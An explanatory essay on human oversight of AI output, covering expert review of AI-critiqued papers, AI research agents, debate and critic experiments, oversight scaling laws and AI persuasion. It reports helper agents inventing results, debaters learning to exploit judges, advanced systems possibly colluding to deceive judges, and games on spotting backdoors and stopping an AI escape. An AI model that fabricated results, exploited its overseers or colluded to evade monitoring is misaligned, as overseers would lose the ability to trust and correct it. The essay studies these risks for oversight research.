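For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently rated the same 908 criticisms. The two agreed 85.8 percent of the time on whether a criticism was correct. That is less impressive than it sounds, because most criticisms were correct, and two people who marked nearly everything "correct" would usually agree too.

The reported figures imply that both scientists called 743 criticisms correct and 36 incorrect, and that they disagreed on the other 129. So when one scientist judged a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only about 36 percent of the time. They agreed 60 percent of the time on how much a criticism mattered, which they rated on a three-point scale.

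An expert who reviews escalated outputs also has to find a few bad items among mostly sound ones. Some of the disagreement may come from the scientists' instructions to mark a criticism "not correct" if they had the slightest doubt or found it unclear. Even so, a developer that relied on one expert's verdict would often have received a different one from another specialist in the same subfield.

### What the code revealed

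About three quarters of the 82 papers came with source code, and half of all the papers had 18 or more code files. One expert was impressed that an AI reviewer had compared a paper's equations with its code, and admitted not doing this regularly because it would take too long.

The most serious discovery was in a manuscript on a wireless health-monitoring patch, which described a sensor that could take up to 800 readings a second. Gemini 3.0 Pro found a half-second pause in the main loop of the sensor's program, which would limit it to about two readings a second. The expert then read the code and found the authors' note that the pause seemed necessary to avoid clogging the port. The expert wrote that if the authors had used this code, the core data were wrong, and they may have taken the measurements through a wire.

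The submitted program might have been a different version from the one used for the paper. Nobody could have raised this possibility from the text alone, and the expert said a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code to find it.

Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed another paper, on predicting which proteins interact, and reported that the code added predictions about the test cases to the model's input before testing the model on those same cases. The expert confirmed this in the code and found a second fault that Gemini had not mentioned.

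In both cases, the experts judged the flaw using evidence they could examine for themselves. They were less independent in choosing where to look, because an AI reviewer had already named the file. An expert who works this way can reject an AI's false accusations, but she may never look at a flaw the AI doesn't mention.

Her verdict becomes even less independent if she asks a second AI system whether the first is right. This is probably common, since Kim and colleagues cite a survey of more than 1,600 researchers in which over half of reviewers had used AI tools while reviewing manuscripts. If the tool she consults misses the same flaws as the AI reviewer, it adds no protection, even though a person is on record as having approved the work.

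### Two AI-written papers, judged by people who knew the subject

Leading journals published the manuscripts in Kim and colleagues' study after review. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined papers written by AI agents. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional computing for experiments.

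One question was whether people can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control each by adjusting the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm that warns when a model making predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data.

Each original paper's authors then graded the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues chose these graders because ordinary conference review is a weak measure of quality. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated.

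The agents did nearly all the engineering without help. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. But the researchers rejected both papers, giving the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper 1 out of 6. A second attempt at the alarm question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had many of the same weaknesses.

The reviewers drew on knowledge that an outsider might lack. The paper described its proposed alarm in two conflicting ways, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto recognised one as an existing method and the other as part of another existing method. He also knew from experience that the signals the agent had tried do not work, so he could accept those negative results while rejecting the agent's conclusion that no such signal could work.

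David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute noticed that the paper on personality lacked an important comparison with a model trained on ordinary instructions. The agent had also tried and failed to produce certain harmful behaviours. Africa knew that these are hard to produce even under good conditions, but he thought the agent failed largely because its training sets were small and improvised.

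An outsider could have seen some of the other problems. Africa objected that the agent had hand-picked the personality traits it measured and that its way of measuring them might be circular. An AI reviewer working for the agent had already raised both points. The AI reviewer of the alarm paper had also noted that the failure of six signals does not prove that no signal can work.

The AI reviewers differed from Kirgis and colleagues mainly in how they weighed the papers' problems. They listed serious faults among many minor ones and usually rated the papers weak rejects, while the researchers saw no case for accepting them. The agents responded to the reviews by adding caveats instead of starting again. Because both papers were poor, the researchers could not tell whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

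The authors knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. They have released the reviews, along with most of the other material, so that others can judge them.

Kirgis and colleagues say that grading in this depth takes days, which is one reason they studied only two papers. They do not report hours, but if an expert needs three eight-hour days per paper, reading 100 papers a week would take 2,400 hours, or 60 full-time people. At two hours per paper, as in ordinary peer review, it would take five people. The developer would also need, for each paper, someone who had already spent months on its research question, which may be impossible if the research is new.

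Even a grader who spent days reading a paper would not learn everything that happened during the work. Members of the team separately examined the agents' code and logs, with help from AI tools whose output they say they verified. They found five cases in which a helper agent had invented or misrepresented results. The main agent had caught all five before the final draft, so the authors who graded the papers would have seen no sign of them.

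The logs also showed that the agents settled on an approach early. The agent working on personality had set aside 42 hours for exploration but stopped after five, having tested only the first of its three planned methods. Africa suspected from the paper alone that the agent had made its choices after seeing the results. Confirming such a suspicion requires a record of what the agent tried and when.

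### Letting a measurement decide

Some research needs much less of this reading because a test can show whether the result works. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents, also running Claude Opus 4.8, that looked for ways to train bad behaviour out of other models. They worked on ten common failures, one at a time, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

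Public benchmarks already measure many of these failures, so an agent could try a training method, look at the scores and try another. The methods it found significantly reduced the failures they targeted and largely preserved the models' general ability. The improvement carried over to a benchmark held back from the search, to audits of the model's behaviour in longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

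The held-back benchmark matters because an agent that tries many methods will eventually get a good score by luck. Suppose it tries 100 worthless methods, and each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the 100 will appear to gain about 5 points, but its expected gain on a fresh test is zero.

A score can therefore replace an expert's reading of the work when it closely tracks what people want and the agent cannot tune its method to the final test. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had no such score, because no benchmark can show whether an experiment is a fair test of an idea. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* makes the same distinction, contrasting its ten failures with problems where success is hard to measure, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows.

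Someone still has to judge the benchmark, much as a mathematician has to judge the statement of a theorem that Lean has checked. A benchmark for deception may cover only some kinds of deception, and a model trained to do well on it may still deceive people in other situations. The longer conversations partly check for this.

Benchmarks are also poor at finding rare behaviour, just as a small random sample of outputs will usually miss a single bad one. A good score doesn't show how the method works or whether it changed something nobody measured. Experts would have to study the method and the training data to find out.

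### Where experts look and where they don't

Experts seem to be best at judging whether a question matters, whether someone has already answered it, and whether the evidence meets the standards of their field. Knowledge of their specialty let them correct the AI reviewers on physics and ecology, and let Nguyen recognise an old method under a new description. Experts are less consistent in judging how serious a problem is, as the 60 percent agreement in Kim and colleagues' study shows.

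Scientists reviewing a paper rarely check the code, the handling of the data, or the many small choices that lead from the data to the result, and often this isn't because they lack the understanding. The expert on the wireless patch could follow the problem in the code once an AI reviewer had pointed it out. Company reviewers at least have the code to look at, whereas a scientist can review a paper without opening a single file.

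The hit rate for research is therefore the chance that the expert opens the part containing the flaw, multiplied by the chance that she then recognises it. If she opens the code for one paper in ten and would recognise a certain flaw in it 80 percent of the time, her hit rate for that flaw is 8 percent. More expertise could raise it to at most 10 percent, whereas opening the code every time would raise it to 80 percent.

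An AI reviewer can help a lot by identifying files that deserve attention, but the expert should also open a few others at random, for the same reason she would review some outputs the filter did not choose. She may still miss a flaw that depends on how several files work together, or on an experiment that the agent ran but left out of the paper.

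## Human judges who hear AI systems argue both sides

In *debate*, two AI systems defend opposing answers to a question, and a person who may know less than either decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. An expert who lets a single AI reviewer choose which files she opens depends on what that reviewer mentions. In a debate, the second system has an incentive to point out what the first leaves out.

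Suppose two AI systems argue over the forty-line login change from the earlier example. One defends the change, and the other wins if the engineer rejects it. The critic therefore looks for the most damaging fault it can demonstrate, and reports that people with expired accounts can still log in. The defender replies that another part of the program blocks those accounts. The engineer can now look for that part, which is much easier than searching the whole change for an unknown kind of flaw.

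### What debate needs from the judge

Debate works only if a false claim is harder to defend than to refute in front of the person judging. This is true in the login debate because the engineer can check whether the code that supposedly blocks expired accounts exists. If the defending system had relied on a property of an encryption method the engineer had never studied, she could only have compared how convincing the two systems sounded.

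The same condition determines what the systems learn if a developer trains them on the judge's verdicts. If the true side wins 70 percent of debates, a system that may choose its side does best by arguing for what is true. If the true side wins only 40 percent, training would encourage the system to argue for what is false.

Whether the condition holds depends on the judge as well as the claim. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Jiang, Chen and colleagues note that Irving and colleagues left open whether people would understand the debates. A person might not be able to tell a sophisticated falsehood from the truth, or might lose track of a long argument.

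Early experiments gave mixed results, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text, but judges did better with a debate than with a single advocate when the debaters could read a text the judge could not see. That advantage shrank when judges could see the text too, according to Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Some of the benefit therefore came from the debaters finding evidence for the judge. This is useful to a reviewer with no time to read thousands of lines of code, but it does not help her understand what she reads.

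### An experiment with people as judges

Carro and colleagues' own study, from October 2026, is the most direct recent test with people. It covered ten scientific and technological developments that the researchers expected most people to know little about:

- supersonic aircraft, and spacecraft that carry civilians
- nuclear fusion, quantum computers and exascale supercomputers
- 3D-printed organs, lab-grown embryo models and mirror-image molecules
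- pictures of black holes, and planets around other stars

The experiment had five versions, with a total of 507 participants recruited online. In the main version, 92 people first said whether they believed a general claim, for example that humans have built supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two more specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After reading a debate about the statements, they chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the debates, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn.

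One question concerned US policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned them, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the government funded exploratory research and then concluded that they were not viable. The debater defending the truth pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. Its opponent argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist," which anyone who remembered Concorde had good reason to reject.

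The number of people who were right rose from 38 of 92 (41.3 percent) before the debate to 53 (57.6 percent) afterwards. The p-value for this increase was .028 after a correction for the number of tests. Nineteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way.

The starting accuracy was below the 50 percent expected from random guessing, partly because the researchers wrote plausible false statements and kept the numbers of people with true and false general beliefs roughly equal. People who began with the false general belief improved most, from 20 to 44 percent, but with only 45 people in this group, its gain was not statistically significant on its own.

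The final accuracy of 57.6 percent is not clearly better than guessing either, because with 92 people the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 47 to 68 percent. Debate improved these people's answers, but the experiment doesn't show that it made them reliable judges.

Reviewers might do better than these participants, who were not experts and could not look anything up. An engineer, for example, can run the code. But reviewers might also do worse, because each question depended on a single fact, while a flaw in a program or a proof may depend on many steps. Domain experts had not verified the statements, and Carro and colleagues caution that the task is simpler than the ones for which people most need help.

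### Using confidence and several judges

People who were more confident after reading a debate were more often right. For this analysis, Carro and colleagues pooled answers from people in the main version and from others who read a debate before discussing it in a group. Overall, 61.3 percent of the answers were correct. Three quarters were correct among the 27.6 percent given with a confidence of at least 85, compared with about 56 percent among the rest. A developer could therefore treat the confident verdicts as fairly good evidence and send the others for further checks.

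People who were less sure beforehand seemed to gain more from debate, by about four percentage points, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Voting helped more than discussion. The researchers sorted 216 people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and counted each group's majority vote. The groups existed only in the analysis, so their members could not influence one another. Accuracy rose from 43.1 percent before the debate to 62.5 percent after it. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

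In another version, 127 people discussed the question in small groups after reading the debate. Their accuracy hardly changed, going from 63.0 percent before the discussion to 62.2 percent after it, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. This favours collecting verdicts separately when several experts judge a debate.

### The claimed benefit for related topics

Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit carries over to related questions, but their statistics do not support this. If the benefit did carry over, one debate could prepare a reviewer for many similar outputs.

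In this version, 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same general topic. After the debate about US policy on supersonic flight, for example, they might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial or a test flight. Their accuracy was 50.6 percent on the first question, before they read the debate, and 58.4 percent on the second, after they read it.

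The two figures come from different questions, and the second set may have been easier, so the eight-point difference may not reflect a real gain. The researchers therefore tested whether 58.4 percent was better than chance, and the corrected p-value was 1.0. Even without the correction, random guessing would do at least this well about 7 percent of the time.

Final accuracy was almost the same whether people answered the question they had read about or a related one. But the confidence interval for the difference runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the benefit might carry over to related questions completely or hardly at all.

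### Weaker AI models as judges

Human judgement is scarce, so a developer might want a weaker but more trusted AI model to judge the debates. Carro and colleagues tried this with eight models, and the results varied widely.

With debate and no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, which could be due to chance. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent, a drop that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Debate made no significant difference to the other three large models.

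The larger models already knew most of the answers, so Carro and colleagues also instructed models to begin with a true or false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly more accurate when it started from the true belief and slightly less accurate when it started from the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, starting from a false belief, improved from 3.5 to 20.2 percent accuracy. But these models had instructions both to argue from a particular point of view and to revise it for good reasons, so some may have been following the first instruction rather than judging the debate.

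GPT-5.2 still did far better than the human judges in the end because it knew more of the facts. But the results show that a method that helps people can fail with a model, which is one more reason to test AI judges before replacing human code reviewers with them.

### When a critic helps

A simpler arrangement uses one AI system to find faults in the work and none to defend it. In 2022 Saunders and colleagues showed that a model's criticisms helped people find flaws in written summaries, and in 2024 McAleese and colleagues showed the same for AI-written code. According to a summary by Elasky and colleagues, both critics sometimes invented problems. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics but produced work that was harder to criticise.

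In a May 2026 study, Elasky and colleagues examined when a critic improves a weaker judge's verdicts. One AI model answered a problem and defended its answer. A second copy of the model, the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual reasoning puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with known answers.

The study compared these verdicts with the judge's verdicts after hearing only the defence, using macro-F1. An F1 score combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages the score for correct answers with the score for wrong ones, so a judge that accepts every answer does badly.

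| Debating model | Judge | Task | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +7.3 or +14.0 points, depending on the instructions |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (could be chance) |

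In the three pairs that improved, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers (a higher hit rate) and rejected correct ones (false alarms) about as often as before. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5 percent of the puzzles by itself, so a critic can help a judge assess work that the judge could rarely have produced. This supports the argument, made in reply to the ceiling claim, that AI assistants can raise a reviewer's hit rate.

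In the pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the criticism for itself. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic was present. The share of gpt-oss-20B's correct verdicts that rested on some checking of its own fell from 67–82 percent to 16–31 percent, as it tended to summarise what the critic had said instead. People who rely too much on an automatic aid can make a similar mistake.

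Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues did not test human judges. Still, before giving its experts an AI critic, a company could cheaply test on outputs with known flaws whether the critic does better than the experts and whether the experts verify the critic's claims.

The debaters' replies to each other made no measurable difference. Nearly all the improvement came from the critic's first statement, so a developer could save money by using a single independent criticism. Human judges might still benefit from the replies. A critic may invent a flaw that an engineer cannot easily dismiss, and the defender's answer might keep her from rejecting sound work.

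Letting the critic agree matters a great deal when most outputs are sound. Suppose experts examine 100 escalated outputs, 99 of them sound, and an AI opponent has to argue against every one. If the experts judge correctly 58 percent of the time, about the final accuracy of Carro and colleagues' participants, they will reject about 42 sound outputs. A critic that may agree would accept most of the 99, and the experts could spend their time on the few it disputes.

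### When the gap in ability grows

A judge may be able to follow systems somewhat more capable than itself but fail with much stronger ones. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how quickly oversight deteriorates as this gap grows, using AI models as both overseers and opponents.

They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. If the overseer has rating *G* in a particular game and its opponent has rating *H*, then:

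chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

With equal ratings, the chance is one half. If the opponent is 400 points ahead, the overseer wins about once in 11 games.

Engels and colleagues rated each model's general ability using a public website where people compare chatbots' answers. They then had models play four games against one another and fitted lines relating general ability to skill in each role. They used these lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed when the stronger system was 400 points ahead in general ability.

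| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a written simulation | 9.4% |

At this gap, the estimated success rate for debate is less than two percentage points above guessing. It is still much higher than the rates for the other games because a judge who picked a side at random would succeed 50 percent of the time, while a random player would almost never win the other games.

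The estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which supervises a stronger one still. A chain makes each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed. If two steps each succeed 80 percent of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 64 percent. Even with the best number of steps, estimated success under all four methods generally fell as the overseen system became stronger relative to the first overseer.

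These failure rates are projected from fitted lines, not observed, and no person acted as overseer. The hidden functions in the coding game were often obvious to people, so the 10 percent figure is weak evidence of how human reviewers would perform. The direction of the results is more informative than the exact figures. Debate does not remove the limit on human review if judges stop doing better than chance as the debaters' lead in ability grows.

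### Persuading a judge without informing her

Debaters are rewarded for convincing the judge, and Jiang and colleagues object that a convincing argument is not always correct. A judge may feel that a debate has made everything clear only because one debater was more persuasive.

AI systems are already very persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared them with people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first released in June 2026. Participants rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI system or a person who argued for it. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved ratings by an average of 8.3 points, compared with 12.9 for AI.

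Much of that advantage seems to come from how much information the AI systems provided. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human writing speed and reply length, they were no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. The limit also cut the average number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12.

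Groups in the study that heard more claims tended to be more persuaded. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people could barely tell them apart. When a larger share of what they heard was false, they were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied. A reviewer who receives 37 claims about a piece of code would need about three hours to check them all at five minutes each.

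Hackenburg and colleagues say that an AI system with the wrong goals might persuade people, including those who audit AI systems. Their experiment did not test debate, because nobody argued the other side. It also could not show whether people moved toward a right answer, because the proposals were matters of opinion.

In the one-sided version of Carro and colleagues' experiment, eighty people questioned a single AI system about a factual claim, and the system defended the answer the researchers had assigned to it, true or false. People's accuracy did not improve, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

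### Whether an equal opponent is enough

Supporters of debate reply that an equally skilled opponent cancels out a persuasive speaker's advantage. Carro and colleagues' figures give this some support. Among people who began with the right answer, 18 of the 41 who heard one side gave it up, compared with only four of the 38 who read both sides. The opponent seems to have helped keep people from being talked out of right answers, though debate corrected wrong answers no more often than a single speaker did. The people who heard one side could also ask questions, so the opponent may not explain the whole difference.

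Similarly, Engels and colleagues found that more capable debating models were no better at misleading the judge, while more capable judges chose the right answer more often. This suggests that the judge's weakness, rather than the debaters' strength, causes most of the failures.

But even if the arguments of two equally persuasive systems cancel each other out, a judge who cannot check the claims that decide the debate can only guess at the truth. The arguments may also stop cancelling out after training. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment in which training debaters with a weaker AI judge raised accuracy on mathematics problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

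One partial remedy is to limit how much the debaters may write, which leaves the judge fewer claims to check. Carro and colleagues set such a limit, and a person could read one of their debates in a few minutes. But a short debate may leave out something the judge needs. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants rated what they had learned roughly 12 points lower on a 100-point scale when the AI had to keep its messages short.

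Jiang and colleagues propose giving the systems a different goal. Each system reads the other's argument, looks for the exact point on which they disagree, and may change its answer. The judge then sees either an agreed answer or a much narrower dispute. When weaker AI models judged expert-level questions, accuracy was 62.1 percent, compared with 49.2 percent for ordinary debate.

The method assumes that both systems are honestly looking for the answer. Jiang and colleagues say it is as vulnerable as debate if one of them is not. In their mathematical model, a judge nearly always accepts what the two systems agree on. That saves work when the systems are trustworthy, but in AI control the judge would accept work with a hidden flaw whenever the second system overlooked the flaw or chose to agree.

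Ordinary debate has a similar weakness, because the developer must choose which system plays the opponent. A second copy of the untrusted system would be as skilled as the first but might share its blind spots. Engels and colleagues also warn that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge instead of competing. An older model that the developer trusts more would be less likely to cooperate with the first system, but it might miss the flaw, or find it and still lose the argument. A developer could compare the candidates by giving each one outputs with known flaws, then recording how often it identifies the flaw and how often an expert still believes the criticism after hearing the defence.
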